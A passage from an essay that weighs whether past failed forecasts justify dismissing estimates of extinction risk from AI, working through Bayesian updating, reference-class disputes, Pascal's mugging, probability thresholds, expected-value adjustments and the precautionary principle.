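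In an appendix, Luu applies this to a forecast that Karnofsky had promoted, about AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The forecast put the chance of such AI arriving at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. The underlying report was hundreds of pages long, but Luu found that its estimate could range from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing became after 2025, a number guessed by someone without deep expertise in chips. He would have had more confidence in a plain guess of 80%, because it would at least be presented as a guess.

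That is a good reason to distrust the precision of the 80%. But a weak method produces errors in both directions, and forecasters in the 2022 tournament mostly underestimated progress in AI. The forecast also covered only when AI would arrive, so even a perfect one would not show how dangerous it would be.

The most thorough version of the case is in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Narayanan and Kapoor consider each way a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic, and conclude that none of them works for extinction from AI:

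- **Counting similar events.** People have compared AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is informative about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
- **Calculating from a theory.** This works for asteroids, where scientists can extrapolate from small impacts and use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.
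- **Trusting the forecaster's judgement.** Without past cases or a theory, they call such probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave extinction from AI by 2100 at least a 12% chance, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave it a chance very close to zero. No test of skill exists that could settle which group to believe.

They suspect that the published estimates are too high partly because of who produces them. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people in the AI safety community can give high estimates to signal commitment. They acknowledge in a footnote that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they find those reasons less persuasive and leave them out. Examining only the upward biases can't establish that the estimates are too high overall.

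### How much a warning should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, makes it possible to test how much a bad record matters. For a warning about a new technology, the formula is:

P(danger given a warning) = P(warning given danger) × P(danger) / P(warning)

P(danger) is called the prior, meaning the probability before anyone hears the warning. Suppose that 0.1% of new technologies would cause a catastrophe, and that people warn about 80% of the dangerous ones and 40% of the harmless ones. Then:

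- The chance that a technology is dangerous and people warn about it is 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008.
- The chance that it is harmless and people warn about it is 0.999 × 0.4 = 0.3996.
- After a warning, the probability of danger is 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.3996), or 0.2%.

The people who issue these warnings have a very poor record, since 99.8% of their warnings are false. But each warning still doubles the probability that the technology is dangerous, because they are twice as likely to warn about a dangerous technology as about a harmless one.

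If people warned about 40% of dangerous technologies and 40% of harmless ones, their warnings would be uninformative, and the probability that a technology is dangerous would stay at 0.1% after a warning. A warning can lower that probability only if people warn about a larger share of harmless technologies than of dangerous ones. This could happen if companies hid the real dangers while the public worried about imaginary ones, but nobody has shown that it usually does.

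The same weak warning has very different effects on a claim of 10%, depending on the prior:

| Prior | After a weak warning (80% against 40%) | How many times likelier the evidence must be if the danger is real, to justify 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001% | 0.002% | 11,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 111 |
| 1% | 2% | 11 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 2.1 |

Someone who raises their estimate of the probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 10% is in effect claiming that their evidence is 111 times as likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. A history of weak forecasts is a good reason to doubt this, and a reader who also starts at 0.1% but thinks the evidence is only twice as likely if the danger is real should lower the 10% to 0.2%. A reader who starts at 5% and judges the evidence the same way ends up at 9.5%, so two people can agree about how weak past forecasts were and still differ almost fiftyfold about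 the risk.

The 80% and 40% are invented, because nobody has counted how often people warn about dangerous technologies and how often about harmless ones.

#### Several warnings, or one warning repeated

Ten weak warnings can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. If each doubled the odds of a catastrophe, together they would multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise a prior of 0.1% to about 51%. But if nine of the ten people got their view from reading the tenth person's argument, their warnings would add almost nothing, and the probability would stay near 0.2%. So it matters how the people who worry about AI came to their views. Many of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended meetings of the same movement, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers.

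#### Warnings that come with evidence

The calculation above treats a warning as a bare statement, but readers can often check the reasons for it. One example is the Challenger launch, which *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) describes. Six months before the launch, a memo warned managers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals that failed, of "a catastrophe of the highest order". On the eve of the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too dangerous to launch. The managers first agreed, then overruled them after NASA officials objected.

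NASA's officials could look at the data on cold seals, so they didn't need to know how often engineers' warnings had come true in general. That general record matters most when listeners can't judge the reasons for a warning. With AI, they can judge them to some extent. Price acknowledges that AI experts are much less directly connected to the danger they warn about than Boisjoly was, since Boisjoly and his colleagues had designed the part whose failure they predicted.

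### Is uncertainty a reason for comfort?

Some writers draw the broader conclusion from the record that nobody should try to reach a probability of catastrophe by argument. The best-known is the economist Tyler Cowen. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023), he points out that nobody at the start of printing or of the fossil fuel era had any real idea of the changes to come. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, under which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He also suspects that long arguments about the future tend towards pessimism, because it is easier to describe how something could be destroyed than how everything might keep working.

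The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), where "MR" is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution. The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander gives the example of astronomers seeing an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. Nobody could predict what the aliens would do, but that uncertainty wouldn't comfort people.

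Alexander's summary is a little unfair to Cowen, who did not say that AI would certainly be fine. Cowen expected a great deal of disruption, supported research on making AI do what people want, and had paid for some of it. He argued for going ahead largely by comparing it with the alternatives. He thought that stopping AI would not preserve the recent period of slow change and American dominance, which was ending anyway, and that waiting might let China take the lead. Someone could accept this and still believe that AI carries a substantial risk. According to a podcast description quoted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he complains that people worried about AI need a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state.

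But Cowen also called existential risk from AI a "distant possibility", and his agnosticism doesn't support that. Each specific scenario may be unlikely, but many different scenarios could lead to extinction, and their probabilities add up. If there are 100 equally likely futures and humans die out in 20 of them, each future has a probability of 1% and extinction has a probability of 20%. Alexander makes a related objection that the number of scenarios depends on how finely somebody divides them. Anyone can make extinction look less likely by listing more scenarios in which humans survive.

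A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* pointed out that radical uncertainty about how safe AI is would make pessimists more optimistic and optimists more pessimistic. An argument from uncertainty that only reassures people must therefore rely on some other assumption.

### Where the prior comes from

That assumption could be a very low prior. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that forecasts should start from base rates, that the base rate of human extinction is zero, and that estimates of the threat from technology should therefore start from zero. Taken literally, this can't work, because under Bayes' rule a prior of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. A person who held it would have to assign zero probability to the catastrophe even while it was happening.

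A sensible version would start from a low number. Alexander imagines somebody arguing that there have been a hundred major inventions since agriculture began and that none of them killed humanity. Laplace's rule then gives a probability of (0 + 1) / (100 + 2), or about 1%, that the next one will. That is lower than most alarming estimates but ten times the prior in the example above. A weak warning would double it to 2%.

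Alexander replies to his imaginary opponent with a different comparison. He says that about a dozen times in human ancestry, a more intelligent species succeeded an earlier one, and the earlier species always died out, which makes the base rate about 100%. This comparison has obvious problems too, because an earlier species may have gradually evolved into the later one without anyone being killed. His point is that both rates are easy to produce but hard to defend. People who argue about AI call this exchange "reference class tennis". It leaves both the sceptics' and the worriers' priors unproven.

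Knowing nothing about AI's effects also doesn't justify any particular prior. Alexander says that somebody who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance. This works for a single meaningless sentence, but not for a set of rival outcomes. "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" can't each have a 50% chance. Alexander doesn't use the rule for AI himself. He estimated a 33% chance of extinction, which he said came from thinking about the question a lot.

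In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal calls a milder form of the same mistake "humility bias". He imagines asking a friend for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption in the next 50 years. The friend knows little about volcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that nothing will happen, and says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so the friend's answer is about 700 times too high. A person can know very little about an event, such as being struck by a particular meteorite, and still have good reason to think it extremely unlikely. The two sides dispute whether extinction from AI is such an event.

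### Is a middling record good enough?

Karnofsky studied the predictions of three science fiction writers, partly in reply to Cowen. He called their record "fine" and concluded that it was no reason to dismiss today's forecasts of AI. Even if today's forecasts were only as good as those of Asimov, who got about half of his difficult predictions right, he thought people should take seriously the idea that this could be the most important century in history. He thought people should also take seriously the possibility that today's forecasts were as bad as Heinlein's. But he expected them to be better, because today's forecasters spend far more time weighing evidence and counterarguments than a novelist giving an interview.

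Luu objects to the last point, arguing that careful-looking procedures don't help if the crucial number is a guess. Stating a probability, as careful forecasters do, doesn't improve a forecast about a poorly understood subject.

Karnofsky's main argument needs a correction, because the success rate of one set of predictions doesn't apply to a much less likely event. Heinlein got one of his 17 difficult predictions right, or about 6%. Suppose well-informed readers at the time would have given each of those predictions a 2% chance. Heinlein's endorsement then roughly tripled the odds. The same increase would raise the chance of a catastrophe with a prior of 0.1% to about 0.3%, far below a terrifying 6%. Even the tripling is uncertain, because one success is far too few to establish it. So a middling record can make an idea worth investigating, as Karnofsky says, without supporting a particular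 alarming estimate.

#### Why forecasters still want numbers

A staff member of the forecasting website Metaculus answered Narayanan and Kapoor with a more practical defence of numerical estimates. Everyone who discusses AI makes claims about the future, including people who call the risk "negligible", and people interpret such words very differently. Numbers make disagreements visible and let people record how they would change their minds.

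An example in the reply supports this more strongly than intended. A sceptic puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. She also thinks there is a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and she would raise her extinction estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. These estimates are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of facing a one-in-a-thousand risk already amounts to 1 in 100,000, ten times her starting figure. Nobody could have found this mistake if she had only called the risk negligible.

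Forecasters have also done well on some events with no obvious reference class. Metaculus opened a question in December 2021 on whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The combined forecast was 34% within days, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, while some commentators were still writing that there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is one success, chosen afterwards, and the forecasters could see troops gathering at the border. It shows that an unusual event can be somewhat predictable, but not that anyone can predict extinction decades ahead, when there may be no comparable warning signs until very late.

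### When a reassuring calculation may be wrong

Doubts about forecasters apply to low estimates as well as high ones. In *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute considered a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The report actually gives the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The total probability has to include the possibility that the argument is flawed:

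P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical line means "given". Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Then:

P(X) = (1/1,000,000,000 × 0.999) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1 in 1,000,000

The result is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. Fouchier's estimate of once in 33 billion years went wrong because it left out that chance.

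A 1 in 1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious errors should be higher. People often make mistakes even in simple arithmetic. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, although they know that a mistake could kill someone.

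"Probing the Improbable" suggests estimating the chance of a flaw in a risk argument in three parts: whether the background theory is good enough for the purpose, whether the model applies the theory properly, and whether the calculations are correct. If the chances of these being true are 99.9%, 99% and 99.9%, the chance that the whole argument is sound is 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.999, or 98.8%. That leaves more than a 1% chance of a flaw, even though each part is at least 99% likely to be sound.

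Particle physics has produced some of the smallest published risk estimates. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist speaking at Oxford about the safety of such experiments mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify such a number. Adding a second, independent argument helps much more than deriving a smaller probability from the first. For the Large Hadron Collider, physicists could also point out that cosmic rays have struck the Earth at higher energies for billions of years. If each of two independent arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

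#### Why doubt usually raises tiny estimates

An error could just as easily have made the estimate too high, but that matters less. titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of deaths followed a power law. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years. titotal doesn't take this answer seriously, because the data cover about three orders of magnitude and the extension covers another seven. titotal also notes that a slight downward bend in the curve would make the probability at least a thousand times smaller.

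If there is a 50% chance that the estimate of 3 in a billion is a thousand times too high, allowing for this only halves it, to about 1.5 in a billion. But allowing for a 1% chance that it is a thousand times too low raises it elevenfold, to about 33 in a billion, because a tiny probability can rise by far more than it can fall.

#### What the formula does to a claim of 10%

Allowing for mistakes barely raises a moderate estimate. Ord and colleagues give the example of a change from 10% to 10.001%. It can lower one a lot, though. If the argument for a 10% risk fails, a reader goes back to whatever she believed before. With a prior of 0.1% and a 50% chance that the argument is sound, the formula gives:

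(10% × 0.5) + (0.1% × 0.5) = 5.05%

If she thinks the argument has only a 10% chance of being sound, she gets about 1.1%. Doubt about an argument moves the estimate towards the prior, so the formula supports both sceptics who cut a 10% estimate because its foundations are weak and worriers who refuse to accept an estimate of one in a billion.

The formula doesn't supply the prior or the probability that an argument is flawed. Narayanan and Kapoor make this objection to a similar remark by Bostrom. No model can calculate the chance that it is itself wrong, so anyone who follows the advice has to guess. This is true, but leaving the possibility of error out of the calculation amounts to guessing that its probability is zero, which is certainly wrong.

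### Who has to prove their case?

Narayanan and Kapoor also have an argument for their conclusion that doesn't require knowing the prior. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, a government that stops companies from openly releasing AI models burdens everyone who would have used them, and it owes those people an explanation. Supporters of the restriction must therefore justify their probabilities, while opponents don't have to prove that the risk is low.

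Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. He thinks anyone who wants to dismiss a warning of human extinction needs a very strong case. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is so dangerous. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free, because convicting an innocent person is such a serious wrong. Price would treat an extinction warning like chest pain, while Narayanan and Kapoor treat a proposed restriction on AI more like a criminal charge.

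Both rules are about what people should do, and neither changes the probability of a catastrophe. A jury can acquit a defendant without finding him innocent. Similarly, the burden of proof can be a reason to oppose a particular law, but it is not a reason to lower the estimate of risk.

Which side bears the burden of proof matters a great deal here because neither side can meet it. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a very crude limit on acceptable risk from AI. The comparison is loose, since there are many flights and humanity would take this risk once. By Ord and colleagues' formula, a reassuring argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed could meet this standard only if the risk were below 1 in 10,000 when the argument is flawed. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no theory or comparison is good enough to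 estimate the risk, nobody can show this, and nobody can show that the risk from AI is 10% either.

Their own recommendations also depend on forecasts. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and promise to argue for this in a later essay. This is a claim about the effect of an untried policy on an unprecedented event, so it needs the same kind of justification that they ask of others.

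### Which mistakes fill the record?

Whether past errors should make people less worried depends on the direction of the errors. Forecasters who predicted a famine that never came were too pessimistic, while those who failed to foresee nuclear weapons were, in effect, too confident that the world would stay as it was. A single success rate counts both as failures, so it doesn't show whether forecasters tend to overestimate or underestimate risk.

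Howard's examples are almost all things that forecasters failed to foresee, such as the developments the 1937 report omitted and the effects of the internet, which he says nobody foresaw in 1985. If anything, these failures are a reason to doubt forecasts of safety. A reader of the 1937 report who concluded that no single bomb would destroy a city in the next ten years would have been proved wrong in 1945.

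The futurists in Luu's review mostly erred by promising too much and ignoring the drawbacks. Several predicted that factories and shops would receive goods exactly when they needed them, but none mentioned that such a system would be fragile, as many industries discovered when the pandemic disrupted supplies in 2020. Failed promises don't show that warnings are usually false. Luu also looked informally at well-known pessimists such as Ehrlich and found them no more accurate than the optimists. This is a reason to distrust confident predictions of doom, but it doesn't support confident predictions of safety.

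Failed predictions about when a technology will arrive matter when a warning depends on that technology. Suppose a forecaster gives a powerful technology a 50% chance of existing by 2050 and, if it exists, a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Her overall estimate of the risk is 10%. If people like her usually expect inventions much too early, a reader might halve the 50% and get an overall risk of 5%. If they have recently underestimated progress, as forecasters of AI benchmarks did, the reader might raise the 50% to 70% and get 14%. Their record of predicting inventions doesn't affect the 20% in either case.

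Howard himself forecast in his post that AI would remain specialised, a claim readers can now check. "No one is trying to build an all-encompassing, universal, AI", he wrote. Companies were building separate systems to drive cars, translate languages, diagnose diseases and play Go, and he saw no reason to expect anything else, because customers wanted specialised tools and a general system would be no cheaper or more efficient.

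That was already wrong in 2017. Google's DeepMind, which built the Go program that Howard credited to Microsoft, had general intelligence as its stated goal. OpenAI, which Musk had helped found two years earlier, had a similar aim. By 2023 one language model could translate, write programs and answer medical questions, and Alexander thought GPT-4 "sort of qualifies as an AGI". Howard was right about some tasks, since cars still rely on systems built for driving. But he was wrong about the main commercial direction of AI, partly because training one large model and using it for thousands of tasks turned out to be a good business.

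The failed forecast removes one of Howard's main reasons for thinking that Musk was wrong about extinction, though general AI could still prove safe. Howard assumed that a trend would continue, which is the mistake he criticised in Kurzweil, and the trend he chose was reassuring.

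## When may a small or unreliable probability be ignored?

The conclusion of the argument from failed forecasts is that people may ignore catastrophes that have only a small probability. Howard supports this by describing what would happen if they didn't. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any chance of it "swamps all other considerations", because infinity multiplied by one in a trillion is still infinity. Every innovation carries some tiny risk of a disaster that nobody has imagined, so a government that reasoned this way would have to forbid them all. But forbidding innovation also carries a tiny risk of extinction, for example from an asteroid that better technology could have deflected, and nobody can say which of two infinite losses is larger.

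This is a good objection to using infinite values, but most warnings of catastrophe don't need them. With finite values, a small enough probability stops mattering much without any special rule. There are about 8 billion people, so a 1% risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, while a risk of 1 in a billion means 8. Governments spend some money on hazards that kill eight people, but they don't reorganise the economy around them.

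In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 1% risk is too large to ignore. They think it would justify raising spending by orders of magnitude and considering a halt to AI development. They also doubt that officials interpret such figures well. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of doom from AI at only 15%, which amounts to 1.2 billion expected deaths if "doom" means extinction.

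Howard's problem returns if we count future people. Suppose humanity could otherwise last long enough for another 10 quadrillion people to live. A 1 in a billion risk of extinction then means an expected loss of 10 million lives, and the loss would be greater with a longer future. So his objection is strong against people who put no upper limit on how much could be lost, but weak against someone who puts a risk at 1% and counts only people alive today.

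### Pascal's Mugging

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence because the possible reward is infinite. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) shows that a finite reward can cause the same problem. In the paper's story, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal replies that a larger promise is less believable. He might give a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting back 100 livres, but a far lower chance of getting back 20,000.

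The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers Pascal extra days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers, and would use them to keep any promise, at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so the expected gain is 1,000 / 10 = 100 days. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so he hands it over.

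Pascal's mistake may be that he abandons his earlier reply and states a single probability for any promise, however large, before the mugger chooses the promise. If his probability fell as fast as the promises grew, no offer would be worth taking. But it is hard to justify a probability that always falls fast enough. *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* gives a version without magic, in which the mugger asks a stranger in a pub for a pint and relies on realistic beliefs about how everyday actions could, with tiny probability, affect humanity's long-term future.

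Pascal's Mugging is a poor comparison for most published estimates of extinction risk, though people sometimes use it to dismiss all worry about extinction. The lowest group estimate in the debate between sceptics and worried experts was 0.12% for AI this century, about 12 trillion times the probability Pascal gave to the mugger keeping his promise.

### Probability thresholds

One way to refuse the mugger is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, traces this proposal to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli and gives three thresholds that later writers suggested. The last column is the expected number of deaths from an extinction risk at the threshold:

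| Writer | Threshold | Basis | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buffon (18th century) | 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a man of 56 dies within a day | 800,000 |
| Condorcet (18th century) | 1 in 144,768 | Difference between the daily chances of death at 47 and at 37 | 55,000 |
| Monton (2019) | 1 in 2 quadrillion | People may choose their own threshold, within reason | 0.000004 |

The philosopher Nicholas Smith makes a weaker claim, which is that people may ignore very small probabilities but don't have to.

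Under Monton's threshold, we could ignore almost none of the risks in debates about catastrophe. Even Fouchier's figure for his influenza research, once in 33 billion years, is far above it. Buffon's threshold would let us ignore many of these risks, but his reason for it is weak. A man of 56 may not worry about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying today, but over a year that daily risk adds up to a 3.6% chance of dying, and many people of that age buy life insurance.

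The same difficulty affects every threshold, because anyone can divide a risk into parts that are each small enough to ignore. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is 12 times Buffon's threshold. Spread evenly over the 77 years to 2100, it is about 1 in 64,000 a year, well below the threshold. Someone using Buffon's rule would therefore have to take the risk seriously when planning for the century and ignore it in every annual budget. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that every version of the rule depends on how people divide up the possibilities.

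Ignoring small probabilities can cause trouble even in a single decision if the outcomes are divided finely enough. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss 2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. If there are 100,000 equally likely results, the player loses a dollar in one, breaks even in another and wins money in the other 99,998. The game is obviously worth playing. But each result has a probability of 1 in 100,000, so a player who uses Buffon's threshold has to ignore all of them.

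Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, offer a repair called tail discounting. A person ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at each end, except to break ties, instead of considering each outcome separately. If humanity could die out in 100 different ways, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000, a person using this method would treat them as a single 0.5% chance of the worst outcome. Pruss's game would also be worth playing under tail discounting.

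Kosonen shows that ignoring probabilities below a threshold has problems of its own. People who do this can accept a series of trades that each look reasonable to them and end up paying for something they could have kept for free. This happens because combining several gambles into one lottery can push a probability below the threshold, so they value the lottery differently from the gambles in it.

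Her most practical objection is about people who act separately. Suppose an asteroid is heading for the Earth, and each of 50,000 defence systems has a 1 in 20,000 chance of stopping it. If all of them fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%. But if every operator ignores chances below 1 in 10,000, nobody fires. The operators could agree to consider their joint chance of success, but then whether one of them should fire depends on what distant strangers can do. People who vote, cut their emissions or fund safety research are in a similar position.

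### Fifty thousand deals with the devil

Critics of thresholds still have to explain why anyone should refuse the mugger. Beckstead and Thomas show how hard this is with a story about a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 0.999, then keeps offering swaps on the same terms. Each swap multiplies the reward by 10 and cuts the probability by only 0.1%, so each seems well worth making. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a less than 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and dies that night.

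Any theory about such choices must accept at least one of three unattractive conclusions:

- **Recklessness.** For any sure benefit, however good, an arbitrarily tiny chance of something sufficiently large is better.
- **Timidity.** Sometimes a person may refuse an arbitrarily large increase in a reward to avoid a tiny fall in its probability.
- **Non-transitivity.** One option can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

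Ignoring probabilities below a threshold leads to timidity and still allows most of the recklessness. Someone who ignores chances below 1 in 10,000 would accept the first 9,205 swaps and refuse the next, although it is just as good as the others. By then she has given up a guaranteed year of life for a ticket with about a 1 in 10,000 chance of working.

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that even a minute probability should not be ignored if the possible benefit is large enough. His example is a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research with a minute chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. The research has the higher expected value. Wilkinson admits that choosing it goes against his intuition, but argues that rejecting such gambles has worse implications. His argument relies on weaker assumptions than expected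 value theory.

One of those consequences is that a person's choices would have to depend on events she can't affect. Suppose she avoids recklessness by putting an upper limit on how good the world can be. If wonderful things happened in a remote galaxy long ago, the world may already be close to that limit, and rescuing millions of people from poverty would add almost nothing. The happiness of the ancient Egyptians would matter in the same way, though it seems irrelevant to whom a charity should help today.

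Wilkinson also doubts that intuitions about tiny probabilities deserve much trust. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These mistakes count against the intuition that a tiny chance is worth nothing, but they don't show that it is worth as much as expected value implies.

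The argument about distant events is weaker than it first seems. It relies on the principle that unaffected events shouldn't matter. Jeffrey Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021), which Kosonen discusses, shows that this conflicts with another very plausible principle. The second principle is that one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value and a higher chance of reaching some. So everyone has to give up an attractive principle, including people who follow expected value.

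Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* compares the situation to a physical theory that works well at ordinary speeds and fails at extreme ones. This seems a reasonable way to approach most real decisions. Engineers and doctors routinely make sensible decisions about chances of 1 in 1,000, even though nobody knows what to do about a chance of 1 in 10²¹.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

Many people who distrust a 1% estimate of extinction risk from AI would accept a 1% estimate based on a century of accident records. They object to the evidence, and ignoring probabilities below a threshold doesn't address that objection. Karnofsky proposed a way to address it in 2011, in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*, published by GiveWell, the charity recommender he co-founded. Some donors had criticised GiveWell for preferring strong evidence to a high estimated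 expected value.

His answer was to treat an estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior, here meaning a belief about how much good actions of that type usually do. If both follow a bell curve, the adjusted estimate is:

(x/s² + m/t²) / (1/s² + 1/t²)

Here x is the estimate and s is its typical error, while m is the prior average and t is how widely actions of that type vary. Suppose the average action achieves 0 on some scale and t is 1. These are the results for a few estimates:

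| Estimate | Typical error | Adjusted estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

When the error in an estimate is as large as the estimate itself, a more spectacular claim counts for less. This resolves the problem of Pascal's mugger, who makes bigger promises without offering better evidence. The blog post *error adjusted expected value* (2011) applies the same idea to danger. It argues that a rough guess about a frightening future technology should influence people much less than an equally high but well-established probability of an asteroid impact.

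Estimates need this adjustment even if they are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one that was overestimated. If ten projects are all worth 0 and each estimate has a typical error of 1, the highest estimate will be about 1.5. A foundation that reads ten reports and funds work on the most alarming risk faces the same bias.

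The weak point of this adjustment is the prior. Under a bell curve with a spread of 1, a true value of 10 is almost impossible, so only excellent evidence could make anyone believe it. But some actions, such as eradicating smallpox, have done thousands of times as much good as the average. If the values follow a power law instead, large values are rare but not absurd, and the adjustment is much smaller. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a friend gives Pascal similar advice about allowing for his own mistakes, and they work out that it would protect him only partly.

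The adjustment also never reaches zero. Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that evidence is often too coarse to distinguish one very small probability from another, so it is sometimes reasonable to round down to zero. This could justify ignoring the mugger. Rounding down is much less plausible for extinction from AI, because estimates from people who have studied the evidence range from 0.1% to 20%, and nobody has a reason to choose zero instead.

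### Precaution and its costs

If nobody trusts any of the probabilities, a government needs another way to decide. The best-known is the precautionary principle, which has mild and strict versions. Governments adopted a mild version in the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under that version, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Under stricter versions, anyone who wants to do something potentially harmful must first prove that it is safe.

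The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strict precautionary principle is paralysing, because precautions carry risks too. A government that bans a pesticide may allow malaria to spread, and one that delays a new drug until it is proven safe leaves some patients untreated. If every possible harm requires precaution, the principle forbids both the pesticide and the ban. In his view, the principle seems workable only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

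A precaution can do more harm than the danger it is meant to prevent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors and electricity prices rose. In a 2019 paper, the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that people then used less heating, which caused at least 1,280 extra deaths from cold in the 21 largest cities by 2014. They concluded that this was more than the accident had killed. The American vaccinations against swine flu in 1976 also did more harm than the flu did.

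Sunstein's objection doesn't affect the mild version of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration, under which uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. But the Declaration doesn't set a minimum probability for a threat, so an activist could use it as Pascal's mugger uses expected value, by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has suggested limiting the principle to realistic threats, and to cases where people have no reliable probabilities and would lose little they care about by choosing the safest option. Many people would say advanced AI fails the last condition, since it might cure diseases.

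### Weitzman and Nordhaus on climate change

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can fail when the chance of an extreme loss falls too slowly as the loss gets larger. He was writing about climate change, where scientists can't rule out warming far greater than they expect.

A simplified example shows the mechanism. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth more to people who have less, and a common assumption is that it is worth 100 times as much to someone with a tenth of the income. Suppose there is a 1% chance that warming cuts the world's income to a tenth, a 0.1% chance that it cuts it to a hundredth, and so on. To work out how much a guaranteed extra dollar would be worth in the future, an economist multiplies each probability by the value of a dollar in that case:

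| World income falls to | Probability | Value of an extra dollar | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/10 | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 100 |

Each row is less likely than the one before but adds ten times as much to the total, so the total grows without limit. This apparently implies that people should give up almost everything they have today to protect the future. If the probabilities fell much faster, the total would be finite.

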